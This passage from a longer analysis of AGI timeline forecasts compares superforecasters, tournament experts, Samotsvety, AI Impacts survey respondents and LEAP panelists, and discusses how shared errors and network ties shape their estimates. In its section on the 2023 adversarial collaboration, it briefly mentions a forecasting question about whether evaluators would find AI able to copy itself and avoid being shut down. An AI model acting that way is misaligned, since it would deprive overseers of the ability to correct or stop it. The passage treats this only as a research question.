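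Asking a model when AGI will arrive is riskier. Its answer may draw on the same forum posts and reports that the forecaster would have read anyway, without making clear how much of it comes from a handful of authors. If the answer matches the forecaster's own view, they could easily mistake it for an independent second opinion. Nobody seems to have measured how often people who publish timeline estimates ask a model for one. Those who do could at least say which model they consulted.

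## Superforecasters in tournaments: a disagreement that debate did not remove

Comparing the network's AGI dates with those of an outside group is a way to test whether membership shapes members' estimates. If people join the network because they already expect AGI soon, or take their dates from colleagues once they have joined, equally informed outsiders should give different dates. The difference should persist after outsiders hear the members' case, because members can pass on arguments and evidence in a debate, but not their trust in particular colleagues or the interests that drew them into the field. If members expect AGI sooner only because they know more, the difference should shrink as they share what they know.

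A lasting difference is therefore some evidence that membership affects estimates, but it isn't proof, because outsiders can also be badly informed or stubborn, or share a mistake of their own. Superforecasters are the outside group that researchers have studied most closely, and in 2022 and 2023 they spent weeks or months debating with people who worry about AI.

### How the 2022 tournament worked

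The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) ran from June to October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 169 people to forecast the risks from AI, nuclear weapons and pathogens and to answer dozens of shorter-term questions. The participants seem to have been 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Hadshar reverses these numbers, but 88 superforecasters answered the questions about AI catastrophe, more than the 80 in Hadshar's count. The institute's full report also lists 80 experts, of whom 32 specialised in AI, 12 in biological risks, 12 in nuclear weapons, 9 in climate and 15 in long-term risks generally.

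The tournament had four stages. Participants first forecast alone. They then worked in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and after that in mixed teams. In the last stage they saw another team's work. The teams wrote up the main arguments behind their forecasts, and the organisers paid for good explanations and for persuading others.

Paying for accuracy was harder, because nobody can check a forecast for 2060 in 2022. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022), Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock had already identified slow feedback as one reason ordinary forecasting tournaments suit such questions badly. For forecasts about years after 2030, the organisers used *reciprocal scoring*, in which participants also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say and scored better the closer they came. Some evidence suggests that people who predict others'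 answers well also make accurate short-range forecasts, but nobody knows whether this holds over decades.

Superforecasters did better than experts at reciprocal scoring, but only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. The two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts. Superforecasters are outsiders to the network, but Hadshar suggests they may have predicted each other better because they are a fairly small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another.

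The experts had much closer ties to effective altruism than the superforecasters. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, according to a passage of the full report that a reader quotes below the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. In the previous year, 44% of the experts and 11% of the superforecasters had spent more than 200 hours working directly on existential risk. The organisers' recruitment methods probably contributed to these differences. They approached universities, research laboratories and organisations that work on existential risk, and advertised on the Effective Altruism Forum in *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*.

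More than half of the experts had apparently never been to a meetup, and a few of the superforecasters had, so comparing the two groups is only a rough way to compare the network with outsiders.

### The dates they gave

One question was when a single AI system would first meet four conditions. It had to pass a two-hour Turing test with judges trying to identify it as an AI, answer questions well across many fields, solve programming problems like those in job interviews, and learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* in at most 100 hours of play.

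| Group | 5% chance by | Median | 95% chance by | People who answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2035 | 2060 | 2120 | 32–34 |
| All experts | 2029 | 2046 | 2097 | 23–24 |
| AI experts only | 2029 | 2046 | 2100 | 9 |

The number of respondents varies because some people left out one of the three dates. At most 58 of the 169 participants answered any part of the question, and only nine of those were AI experts.

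Hadshar calls the range from the first date to the last a 90% confidence interval. It seems to run from the median of participants' own 5% dates to the median of their 95% dates, so it describes how unsure a typical participant was. It doesn't measure how precisely a group's median can be estimated from two or three dozen people's answers. Each group's median falls well inside the other's range, so a typical member of either group evidently didn't rule out the other group's median date.

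Both groups also estimated the probability that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by a given year that AGI exists. The superforecasters' medians were 1% by 2030, 20.5% by 2050 and 74.8% by 2100, and the experts' were 3%, 45.5% and 85%. Drawing a straight line between the 2050 and 2100 medians puts even odds at about 2077 for the superforecasters and 2056 for the experts. This gap of about 21 years is in the same direction as the first, but no more than 15 experts answered.

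A survey after the tournament, with more respondents, gave a different impression. It asked how likely it was that, by 2070, cheap AI systems would be able to replace human labour fully or would have changed the world about as much as that would. The median was 13% among 78 superforecasters and 25% among 59 experts, so both groups thought this unlikely.

The wording must explain part of this, because superforecasters had given Bostrom's AGI a higher probability by 2050 than they gave this AI by 2070. But the experts who chose to answer the Bostrom question may also have expected AGI sooner than the rest. If the same was true of the two dozen who gave a date for the four-part test, 2046 is too early to represent the experts as a whole. The survey offered no prizes and involved no teamwork, so its answers may reflect less thought.

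The superforecasters also disagreed with the inputs to Cotra's 2020 report. Hadshar put some of their forecasts into the model but kept Cotra's estimate of how much computing power a transformative AI would need. The probability that someone could afford this much by 2050 fell from about 46% to about 20%. With the same inputs, the model gave about 35% by 2070, but the superforecasters themselves put the probability of transformative AI by then at 3.8%, in a survey that defined it by a year of more than 15% growth in world output. They seem to have doubted either the model as a whole or that such an AI would make the economy grow that fast.

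The Forecasting Research Institute found that few people changed their minds during the debate, even among the most active participants. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) likewise reports that neither side materially changed the other's views. These findings cover the forecasts in general and risk in particular, so they don't establish how far the dates moved. But a 14-year gap remained when forecasting closed on 31 October, after four months.

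### The larger gap is about extinction

The tournament is better known for a different disagreement, over the risk of an AI catastrophe. The median AI expert put the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. (The organisers counted a population below 5,000 as extinction.) For AI causing a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the figures were 12% and 2.13%.

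Different expectations about when AGI will arrive explain only a small part of the gap between these figures, although people sometimes cite the figures as evidence that superforecasters expect AGI much later. Hadshar reports that, in a survey after the tournament, participants also estimated the risk of extinction assuming that AGI would exist by 2070. The superforecasters' median rose to 1% and the AI experts' to 6%. The experts' estimate was then six times the superforecasters', compared with about nine times among the same respondents without the assumption.

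The extinction figures are therefore weak evidence about timelines. Someone can consistently think superforecasters are wrong about the danger but right about the dates, or the reverse.

### What a gap of fourteen years implies

The gap in dates gives a rough idea of how large the groups' shared errors are. Write c₁ for the experts' shared error and c₂ for the superforecasters'. In large groups the private errors nearly cancel, so the gap D between the medians is close to c₁ − c₂. Now suppose that neither group tends to be early or late, that their shared errors have the same variance τ², and that these errors are independent of each other. The expected value of D² is then 2τ², which gives

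τ ≈ 14/√2 ≈ 10 years

Each group's shared error would typically be about ten years. If members' private errors were typically 20 years, the correlation ρ between two members would be 100/(100 + 400), or 0.2, and a group of any size would be worth at most five independent forecasters.

This estimate rests on a single observation, so it is very imprecise. If the shared errors follow a normal distribution, a 90% confidence interval for τ runs from 5 to about 158 years. The upper end is useless because two groups with enormous errors can make similar forecasts by chance. The lower end is more informative, because if shared errors were typically smaller than five years, two groups' forecasts would differ by at least 14 years less than 5% of the time.

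The other assumptions matter as well:

| Change in the assumptions | Typical shared error |
|---|---|
| None | 10 years in each group |
| Private errors of 20 years, with 33 and 24 people | 9 years in each group |
| Shared errors correlated at 0.5 between the groups | 14 years in each group |
| Superforecasters' shared error twice the experts' | 6 years for experts, 13 for superforecasters |

The groups were almost certainly not independent. They had been in contact for months before the forecasts closed, and some of the teams' written arguments drew on the network's work. One team cited Cotra's report, her later post moving her dates earlier, Holden Karnofsky's probabilities, the Metaculus medians and the AI Impacts survey. It also argued that it might be wise to defer somewhat to people who had thought hard about the question. An error that both groups took from these sources would not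 show up in the gap between their forecasts, so their shared errors are probably larger than the simple calculation suggests.

For the same reason, the gap can't show a bias that both groups share. If AGI arrives in 2035, the experts' median will have been 11 years too late and the superforecasters' 25. The calculation also doesn't show that the network is the group in error, since it treats the two groups alike.

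### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried experts

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a smaller study to find out why the two sides hadn't converged. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* describes the study, which was an *adversarial collaboration*, where people who disagree work together to identify the source of their disagreement.

The sceptical group had nine superforecasters and two experts. The concerned group had eleven experts, whom the institute found through the wider effective altruism community and staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study. This is much closer to a comparison of network members with outsiders than the tournament was. But the institute chose people because they disagreed strongly about the danger, so the gap between them may not be typical of the two communities. The study is more useful for testing whether debate closes such a gap.

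Participants spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and talking, partly on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours and the median concerned participant spent 31 hours. Their main task was to look for *cruxes*, questions that would mostly resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100.

During the project, the median estimate of that risk rose from 0.10% to 0.12% among the sceptics and fell from 25% to 20% among the concerned. Many participants said that arguments made during the project weren't the reason they had changed their estimates. The institute thinks poor engagement is unlikely to explain the remaining disagreement, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

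The search for cruxes, questions whose answers could narrow the disagreement, also had little success. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. For the median pair of participants, the answer would be expected to close only 1.2 percentage points of the 22.7-point gap between their forecasts.

The two groups largely agreed that powerful AI would arrive this century. The sceptics gave a median probability of 90%, and the concerned group 88%, that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. Doubts about whether such AI would arrive by 2100 therefore explain little of their disagreement about this century's risk. They may still have disagreed about the date, since someone who expects such AI in 2035 and someone who expects it in 2070 can both be 90% sure of seeing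 it by 2100.

They disagreed widely about what happens next. When the institute asked when AI would replace humans as the main force that determines the future, the median answer was 2045 among the concerned and 2450 among the sceptics. This is also a disagreement about timing, but about the time between powerful AI and AI that runs the world. The institute says it can't yet explain well why the sceptics expect that interval to be so long. The groups' estimates of the probability of severe harm from AI over the next thousand years were fairly close, with medians of 40% for the concerned and 30% for the sceptics.

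The institute found that the groups started from different assumptions, though it doesn't estimate how much of the dispute came from these prior beliefs and how much from timelines. The sceptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned often started from the observation that when a more intelligent species arrives, less intelligent ones tend to die out. They also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, which the sceptics thought a poor guide to the future.

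A commenter on the institute's summary reads this last contrast differently, arguing that anyone who predicts a break with the past has to explain why the past is no guide, which takes a longer argument than pointing to the historical record. The concerned group may not prefer theoretical arguments in general. Testing this would require asking the same people about other subjects, including some where the sceptics would have to argue for an unprecedented outcome.

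### The gap in 2026

The most recent comparison comes from LEAP, a repeated survey that the Forecasting Research Institute plans to run for three years, according to its *Introducing LEAP*. The experts on the panel include computer scientists, people from AI companies, economists and policy researchers, and the survey also covers 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. People close to the network also take part. The organisations with the most policy researchers on the panel include Epoch AI, RAND and the Centre for the Governance of AI, but also the Brookings Institution, the Carnegie Endowment and AI Now, which don't belong to the network.

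In the survey of April and May 2026, the experts' median year for AGI was 2050, and they put the middle half of their probability between 2039 and 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047, slightly earlier than the experts', although they had given later dates than the experts in the tournament.

LEAP's demanding definition of AGI covers *every* mainly non-physical occupation, so an AI that could do everything a programmer, lawyer and accountant does would fail if it couldn't match a good psychotherapist. This pushes these dates later, and the requirements on cost and commercial availability push them slightly later still.

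The dates are also conditional on the panel agreeing before 2100 that AGI exists. Both groups gave this a median probability of 80%. A typical expert therefore gives agreement an even chance by the year when the conditional probability reaches 62.5% (0.5/0.8). Interpolating between the published figures puts that year in the late 2050s.

People asked what the panel will agree on must also predict other people's opinions. A panelist might expect AGI in 2040 but think her colleagues won't agree that it has arrived until 2045. The institute corrected its report on the first LEAP surveys after readers objected to how it presented a question of this sort.

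The 13-year difference between 2060 and 2047 is therefore not a reliable measure of how far superforecasters have changed their estimates. The stricter definition makes the 2026 date later than it would otherwise be, and the condition makes it earlier. The comparison between the two groups in 2026 is sounder, because both answered the same question at the same time.

A question that LEAP asked twice provides better evidence of movement. Panelists predicted how important AI would be by 2040 on a scale where 7 means the most important technology of a decade and 8 the most important of a century. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 in nine months and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. The gap fell by about half, from 0.36 to 0.17. The superforecasters also expected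 AI to manage eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, two years earlier than the experts expected.

Superforecasters changed their minds about AI between two surveys, each of which takes experts a median of 44 minutes (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). Months of debate in 2022, by contrast, had changed few people's minds. The most likely reason for the shift is that the superforecasters had watched AI improve for nine months, though panelists may also have talked to one another or read the earlier results.

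LEAP's headline figures don't show whether the network still disagrees with outsiders, because most of LEAP's experts are themselves outsiders. In the tournament, superforecasters gave later dates than a group of experts with many ties to effective altruism, but in LEAP they give about the same dates as a much broader group of experts. This could be because the 2022 gap came from the network and not from expertise as such. It could also be because superforecasters moved to earlier dates as the evidence accumulated, and the change in their other forecasts makes that at least part of the explanation.

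The best-known forecasters in the network gave much earlier dates that spring. Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder was mid-2028. An Automated Coder is a far narrower milestone than LEAP's AGI, so the two-decade gap between these dates doesn't measure disagreement. The claim that superforecasters and experts persistently disagree about dates no longer holds. It remains plausible that superforecasters persistently disagree with the network, but this has not been measured.

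### Why debate changed so little

Participants may have failed to agree in 2022 because they had little reason to listen to one another. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues favour a version of this explanation. They argue that perfectly rational forecasters would have moved their forecasts closer together, but that people tend to look for evidence that confirms their view when any embarrassing result is far off. They note that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and overestimated other people's long-range forecasts.

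The first of these facts is weaker evidence than it looks, because someone who sincerely expects dangerous AI in the 2040s will give ordinary forecasts for 2024 and extreme ones for 2100 even without bad incentives. The second fact fits their explanation, but it also fits people who misjudge how common their view is because they spend most of their time with others who share it.

Participants' accounts suggest more ordinary problems. The tournament had 59 questions, and the organisers asked people to concentrate on at least 15 of them. One participant remembered working with a dozen mostly anonymous usernames and waiting more than a week for replies, by which time the details were forgotten. Another wrote that effort had already faded by the time the two groups met. About 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. These problems would make debate less effective,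 but they can't be the whole explanation, because the groups' forecasts also barely changed in the 2023 study, which had one topic, video calls and far more hours per person on that topic.

Another possibility is that the superforecasters knew too little about AI. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, wrote about taking part in the tournament. In the passages that Astral Codex Ten quotes, he recalls that many superforecasters suspected recent progress was the same kind of hype that had led to disappointment before, and that he couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. But he thought he knew as much about AI risk as any of the experts he dealt with, and he noticed none with substantial expertise in machine learning. He met only a small fraction of the participants.

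The AI specialists and the experts as a whole gave the same median date, 2046, and almost the same probability of Bostrom affirming AGI by 2050 (46% and 45.5%). This suggests that knowledge of AI was not what made people expect it early, since the specialists should then have given earlier dates than the experts on nuclear weapons, disease and climate. But only nine specialists answered one question and five the other, so a real difference could easily have gone unnoticed. Still, the superforecasters and the experts also gave similar forecasts of how AI would score on three benchmarks by 2030, so it doesn't seem that one side simply hadn't followed the field.

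The two sides may have drawn different conclusions from the same facts. Superforecasters are known for starting from *base rates*, or how often similar things have happened before. One team in the tournament reported that its members with early dates projected the progress of the last few years forward, while the others stressed that people had been making overoptimistic predictions about AI for about 75 years. Debate can't easily settle this, because each side accepts the other's facts but thinks its own are more relevant.

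This is probably the best single explanation of the superforecasters' side of the gap. It fits the 2023 study, where the sceptics assumed that the world changes slowly, and LEAP, because people who trust the record will update their forecasts as it changes. It means that the superforecasters' agreement needs discounting too, because a flaw in their shared method would affect most of their dates.

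The direct evidence that the network itself influences forecasters is only suggestive. In the 2023 study, one of the most informative questions for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk, so people on both sides expected to follow their group. They may have been deferring to their peers, or they may have reasoned that their peers would only change their minds for a good reason.

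Membership, at least as measured by meetup attendance, can hardly explain the whole gap in dates, though. The share of people who had attended a meetup differed by 33 percentage points between the groups. For that alone to put the average dates 14 years apart, attendees would have to expect AGI about 42 years earlier than otherwise similar people who hadn't attended. The calculation is crude, because it treats medians as averages and because the two dozen experts who gave a date may have had closer ties to the network than the other experts. Reading the forums may also matter more than going to a meetup. But so large an effect is hard to believe, so something else, such as the superforecasters' reliance on base rates, probably produced much of the gap.

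A direct test would compare people within each group. The institute asked participants whether they had attended a meetup, so it could check whether experts who said yes gave earlier dates than experts who said no. With only about 24 experts, it would be hard to tell anything but a very large difference from chance.

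## Groups that separate membership from forecasting skill

The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave later dates than the experts. They were less likely to belong to the network, and they all had a record of accurate forecasting. Either difference could explain the later dates. Separating their effects requires also looking at good forecasters who are close to the network and outsiders with no particular forecasting record.

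Rough examples of both exist. The estimates below all date from June 2022 to January 2023, because forecasts have shifted too much since then to compare estimates from different years.

| | Strong forecasting record | No such record required |
|---|---|---|
| Closer to the network | Samotsvety: AI passes a hard Turing test; January 2023; 2041 | Tournament experts: four-part test; October 2022; 2046 |
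| Further from the network | Tournament superforecasters: four-part test; October 2022; 2060 | AI Impacts respondents: HLMI; summer 2022; 2060 |

At face value, groups closer to the network give dates 14 to 19 years earlier, while a forecasting record is associated with a difference of at most five years.

The right-hand column, however, is weaker evidence than it looks. Fewer than half of the tournament's experts had ever been to an effective altruism meetup, so they are a mixed group. HLMI is also a much harder target than the four-part test, because a machine could chat, code and play an Atari game well without doing every human job more cheaply. The machine-learning researchers would presumably have given an earlier date for the four-part test, perhaps as early as the experts' 2046. The left-hand column compares more similar questions, so the argument has to depend mainly on Samotsvety.

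### A forecasting team close to the network

Misha Yagudin, Nuño Sempere and Eli Lifland started Samotsvety as a team on the forecasting platform INFER. The team came first in 2020 and 2021, according to Samotsvety's *Team achievements*. Its relative score in 2021 was −3.26, against −0.89 for the runner-up (lower is better). The founders then invited other people with strong records. Some joined through social connections, which Lifland admits made the group "a bit more EA-skewed" (Samotsvety (2022)).

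Samotsvety lists sixteen members and marks eight as superforecasters, including at least four of the eleven people who made its 2022 forecasts. One member worked at the Forecasting Research Institute and another at Metaculus, and Lifland later joined the AI Futures Project. Samotsvety names no funder on its home page, where it invites requests for consulting. But organisations in the network requested its AGI forecasts. The FTX Foundation, the charity of the cryptocurrency exchange, requested the 2022 forecasts, and Epoch requested the 2023 ones.

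In September 2022, the eleven forecasters gave AGI a 32% chance of arriving within 20 years and a 73% chance by 2100. In January 2023, eight members gave it a 31% chance by 2030, 63% by 2050 and 81% by 2100 (Samotsvety, 2023). Their individual medians ranged from 2034 to 2060, with a mean of 2041 and a median of 2038. The mean is later because of two late answers.

The group doesn't seem to have published a joint estimate since. Lifland's later forecasts with the AI Futures Project give much earlier dates, but they don't show what the other members think.

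Samotsvety's 2023 forecast was for an AI that could pass as human before hostile judges, competing against people who had better general knowledge than 95% of the population and could consult experts. This looks harder than the tournament's Turing test, so the gap between Samotsvety and the superforecasters would probably be larger if both had used the same definition. But the timing may exaggerate the gap, because OpenAI released ChatGPT a month after the tournament's forecasts closed and two months before Samotsvety met.

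The September 2022 forecast avoids that problem. It also defined AGI in nearly the same way as the survey taken after the tournament, as AI that would change the world as much as cheap, full substitutes for human labour. The median superforecaster in that survey put the probability at 13% by 2070. Samotsvety had already given 32% by late 2042, and linear interpolation between that and its figure for 2100 gives about 52% by 2070, which is four times the superforecasters' figure and twice the experts' 25%.

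Eleven skilled forecasters looked at the same case as the typical superforecaster and found AGI far more likely. A strong record on short-term questions therefore doesn't by itself lead people to late dates. This rules out one easy explanation of the tournament, that skilled forecasters recognize flaws in a case that convinces less careful people.

### Interest, reading or company

To reduce worries about group bias, Lifland published a separate figure for the five forecasters who hadn't been highly engaged in effective altruism before joining Samotsvety.

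| Question, September 2022 | All 11 | The 5 less engaged |
|---|---|---|
| AGI within 20 years | 32% | 26% |
| AGI by 2100 | 73% | 77% |
| Existential catastrophe from AI, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 38% | 23% |

The five gave AGI a slightly lower chance in the near term and a slightly higher one by 2100. Linear interpolation between their two figures gives about 51% by 2070, almost the same as for the whole team. Earlier involvement in the movement seems to have had little effect on estimates of when AGI would arrive, though it may have had more on estimates of its danger. The groups had only five and six people, so only a large difference would have been noticeable.

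The comparison also describes people only as they were before they joined. Several of the five became more involved in effective altruism afterwards. Most of the team had read or at least skimmed a report on power-seeking AI by Joe Carlsmith, who worked at Open Philanthropy, and they discussed it section by section over several weekly meetings. All eleven had encountered the network's arguments and some of its members before anyone asked for their forecasts.

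Lifland's ranking of the sources he would defer to on AI risk suggests one way that influence could spread. He put people such as Cotra and Carlsmith first, Samotsvety second and superforecasters third, though he said he was biased about the order of the last two. However, he had expected "tons of skepticism" when the team discussed Carlsmith's report and was surprised to meet much less, which suggests that he had not picked the members for their views on AI.

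Samotsvety's forecasters may also have joined the exercise because they were already interested in AI. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, published by 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that belongs to the network, makes this point, and Samotsvety raised it too. Nearly the same people took part in both rounds, so the second can't be used to check the first.

When Samotsvety explained its 2023 update, it said some members still gave substantial weight to sceptical starting points such as Laplace's rule, which estimates the chance of something unprecedented from how long it has failed to happen. But the group as a whole had moved towards thinking about AI progress year by year, including the chance of a slowdown or a war over Taiwan. Its members had also spent a lot of time using the latest models.

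Under Laplace's rule, if n years have passed without AGI, the probability that the next m years also pass without it is

(n + 1)/(n + m + 1)

By the end of 2022, 66 years had passed without AGI since the field of AI got its name in 1956. Under Laplace's rule of succession, that record implies a 67/95 probability of no AGI by 2050, or a 29% chance that it arrives. The tournament's superforecasters gave a 20.5% chance that Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI exists, and Samotsvety gave 63% for its own version of the question. The starting year is arbitrary, but the superforecasters' estimate is about what a cautious use of the historical record would produce, while Samotsvety's is much higher.

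People in the network may have persuaded Samotsvety to rely less on the record, which would be an improvement if their arguments were good. Prior interest in AI and the company people keep probably contributed alongside reading, since the sceptics in the 2023 study, mostly superforecasters, put in a median of 80 hours and hardly changed their estimates of AI risk. But the institute had chosen those sceptics for their strong disagreement, so they may have been unusually hard to persuade.

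Nobody seems to have tried a cleaner test, which would randomly assign superforecasters to spend a few months either in a team like Samotsvety or in a team of outsiders with the same reading list.

### Machine-learning researchers, answering the network's questions

The largest source of estimates from outsiders without a forecasting record is the series of surveys that AI Impacts has run since 2016. The respondent counts come from AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, and most of the dates come from *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), by the Hungarian news site Portfolio.

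| Survey taken | Respondents | Even odds of HLMI by |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 |
| June–August 2022 | 738 | 2059 or 2060, depending on the publication |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 |

AI Impacts published the latest round only in September 2026, but its estimate of 2042 predates most of the evidence that changed other forecasters' estimates in 2025 and 2026. The same researchers might well give an earlier date today.

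AI Impacts sent survey invitations to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading venues in 2023, and 2,052 replied, or 10%. It then removed people it had invited by mistake. If researchers who expect AGI soon are more likely to respond, the survey's timeline estimates will be too early, and a larger sample with the same response rate wouldn't correct this.

Another gap in the sample probably skews the results the other way, toward scepticism. Portfolio reports that the survey probably underrepresents researchers at leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at these venues. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), based on interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025, found that academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at leading companies. The survey therefore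 draws mostly on the more sceptical group. The company researchers can see unreleased systems, but they work for firms that benefit from excitement about AI.

The respondents may be outsiders, but AI Impacts belongs to the network and wrote the questions, and its wording strongly affects the answers. In the December 2024 survey, researchers asked about HLMI gave it a 50% chance of arriving by 2042, while those asked when every occupation could be automated gave a 50% chance only by 2098. Portfolio reports that the authors don't know why the gap is so large.

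AI Impacts asks both questions and publishes both answers. This is good evidence against deliberate slanting, because it could have dropped the occupations question if it had wanted to produce early dates. Still, an organisation with a different outlook might have put 2098 in its headline.

The analysts' choices also affect the dates. Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. Analysts then have to fit a continuous curve to each response and combine the curves, and both steps call for judgement (Adamczewski, 2024, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*). The published year is where the combined curve crosses 50%.

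The changes between rounds are more trustworthy than any single date. If a question's wording shifts every round's answer by the same amount, comparing rounds removes the effect. The answers to both questions moved earlier in each of the last two rounds, from 2060 to 2047 to 2042 for HLMI and from 2164 to 2116 to 2098 for full automation. The comparison is imperfect because the pool of people invited has changed. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) covered authors from only two conferences, NeurIPS and ICML.

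Lifland gives such surveys little weight. He thinks most AI experts have incoherent views on the subject because they don't see forecasting the effects of very powerful AI as their job. The 56-year gap between the answers to the two questions supports his view. But people who rarely think about AGI dates have probably also spent little time with the network's estimates. This makes them less reliable individual forecasters, but a more useful check on the network than their skill alone would suggest.

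### Economists, superforecasters and the public

In a study published in 2026, Ezra Karger, who also worked on the 2022 tournament, and his colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 27 people from the AI industry, 25 AI policy specialists, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. All the groups answered the same questions, which avoids the problem of comparing different definitions. Participants read three scenarios for AI progress up to 2030 and judged how likely each was.

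*How fast is AI going to develop?*, a summary of the study in the newsletter Klement on Investing, reports that the groups gave rather similar answers. The AI specialists and the public gave somewhat more probability to rapid progress towards something like AGI, while the superforecasters leaned towards the slow scenario. Disagreement was far greater within groups than between them. *Expert survey sees higher GDP growth, job losses from AI* (Chivers, 2026), which seems to describe the same survey, reports that the experts expected significant advances by 2030.

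LEAP asked its panelists a similar question, but had them predict each other's opinions. The average expert expected 23% of the panel to say in 2030 that the rapid scenario had come closest to the truth, according to the Forecasting Research Institute.

The 401 members of the public leaned the same way as the AI specialists, though few of them can have had contact with the network's forums. If the network were the main reason people expect rapid progress, the public should have been among the most sceptical groups. They may have got their expectations from news coverage, some of which quotes members of the network, or from using AI products.

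The superforecasters' caution is harder to interpret, because in LEAP's survey of April and May 2026 they expected faster progress than the experts did. Which group expects faster progress evidently depends on the question, when it is asked and who counts as an expert.

The groups in the study disagreed more about the economy. Only the industry insiders expected economic growth above 4% a year even if AI progressed rapidly, according to Klement on Investing. Klement suspects them of talking up their own business. They may also know something the economists don't. A group that doubts AI will speed up growth should give a late date for transformative AI when the definition requires a growth explosion, regardless of when it expects capable machines.

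### The outsiders share errors too

It would be inconsistent to discount the network's agreement for correlation and then treat 38 superforecasters or 1,580 researchers as that many separate opinions.

Superforecasters qualified through a few tournaments and platforms, learned similar techniques and tend to start from base rates, so they would share any error that base rates produce. There are also few of them, so the tournament, LEAP and Karger's study probably have some participants in common. Superforecasters were cautious in both the tournament and Karger's study, but that may be partly because some of the same people took part in both.

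Machine-learning researchers' forecasts show evidence of a large shared error even though AGI hasn't arrived. Their combined date for HLMI moved from 2060 in 2022 to 2047 in 2023, so at least one of the two answers must be off by 6.5 years or more. If the true date is 2047, the 2022 answer was 13 years too late, and if it is 2053 or 2054, the two answers missed by about the same amount in opposite directions. By the same reasoning, the shift from 2061 in 2016 to 2042 in 2024 implies that at least one of those answers was off by 9.5 years or more.

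Individual errors can hardly explain the shift, because they mostly cancel out across hundreds of respondents. Changes in who was invited could explain some of it, but most of it probably came from researchers reacting to the same products, above all ChatGPT. They may have been right to react, but if so, hundreds of them had given estimates that were too late the year before.

LEAP's experts gave a median forecast of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030 for the best AI score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. Although the panel was chosen for its breadth, its typical expert had placed that result about five years too late. One test is weak evidence about AGI, but it shows that recruiting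 from many professions doesn't prevent panelists from making the same mistake.

### Two correlated groups are better than one

Each of these groups may provide only as much information as a handful of independent forecasters. Consulting two groups is still better than consulting one, and the benefit is clearest when they disagree.

If the network forecasts AGI in 2040 and an outside group using the same definition of AGI forecasts 2060, at least one of them is wrong by ten years or more. A reader who had seen only the network's forecasts, all close to 2040, would have had no reason to suspect an error that large. The gap doesn't show which group is wrong, but it shows that a narrow range around either date would be overconfident.

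The midpoint is also a safer guess than a group picked at random.

| AGI arrives in | Error of 2040 | Error of 2060 | Average of the two errors | Error of 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 10 years | 30 years | 20 years | 20 years |
| 2045 | 5 years | 15 years | 10 years | 5 years |
| 2055 | 15 years | 5 years | 10 years | 5 years |
| 2070 | 30 years | 10 years | 20 years | 20 years |

The midpoint's error is smaller than the average of the two groups' errors if the true date lies between their estimates. If AGI arrives before 2040 or after 2060, the midpoint's error equals that average, because both groups have missed in the same direction.

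Averaging two groups' forecasts helps less as the errors shared within each group become more correlated across the groups. If the error each group's members share is typically ten years, averaging reduces it to about seven years when the two groups' errors are uncorrelated, but only to 8.7 years when their correlation is 0.5.

Samotsvety and the tournament's superforecasters come fairly close to such a pair. Samotsvety relied increasingly on a detailed picture of AI progress and the superforecasters mainly on the historical record, so a flaw in one method needn't affect the other. Their forecasts still had sources in common, including Open Philanthropy's reports, and both groups finished before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. If AGI arrives in the next few years, both forecasts will have been too late, and the 19-year gap between them will not have been a sign of that error.

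## What the resolved forecasts show

Many people who forecast when AGI will arrive have also answered questions about nearer events, such as how well AI would do on a mathematics test or how much AI companies would earn, and some of those questions have resolved. On most of the resolved questions about AI, the outside groups expected too little progress, and forecasters in or near the network came closer.

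A group's members may all score well because they copied one good forecaster, so high scores don't show that they are independent. But when members miss an outcome, their scores can be used to check whether they missed it in the same direction.

### The tournament's questions on AI

In *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the Forecasting Research Institute scored the 38 questions from the 2022 tournament that had resolved by mid-2025. The main results on AI concern four questions. Three were about scores on MATH (competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice exams) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The fourth was about when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025.

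The table shows the probability that each group gave to what happened, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

| Question | AI specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
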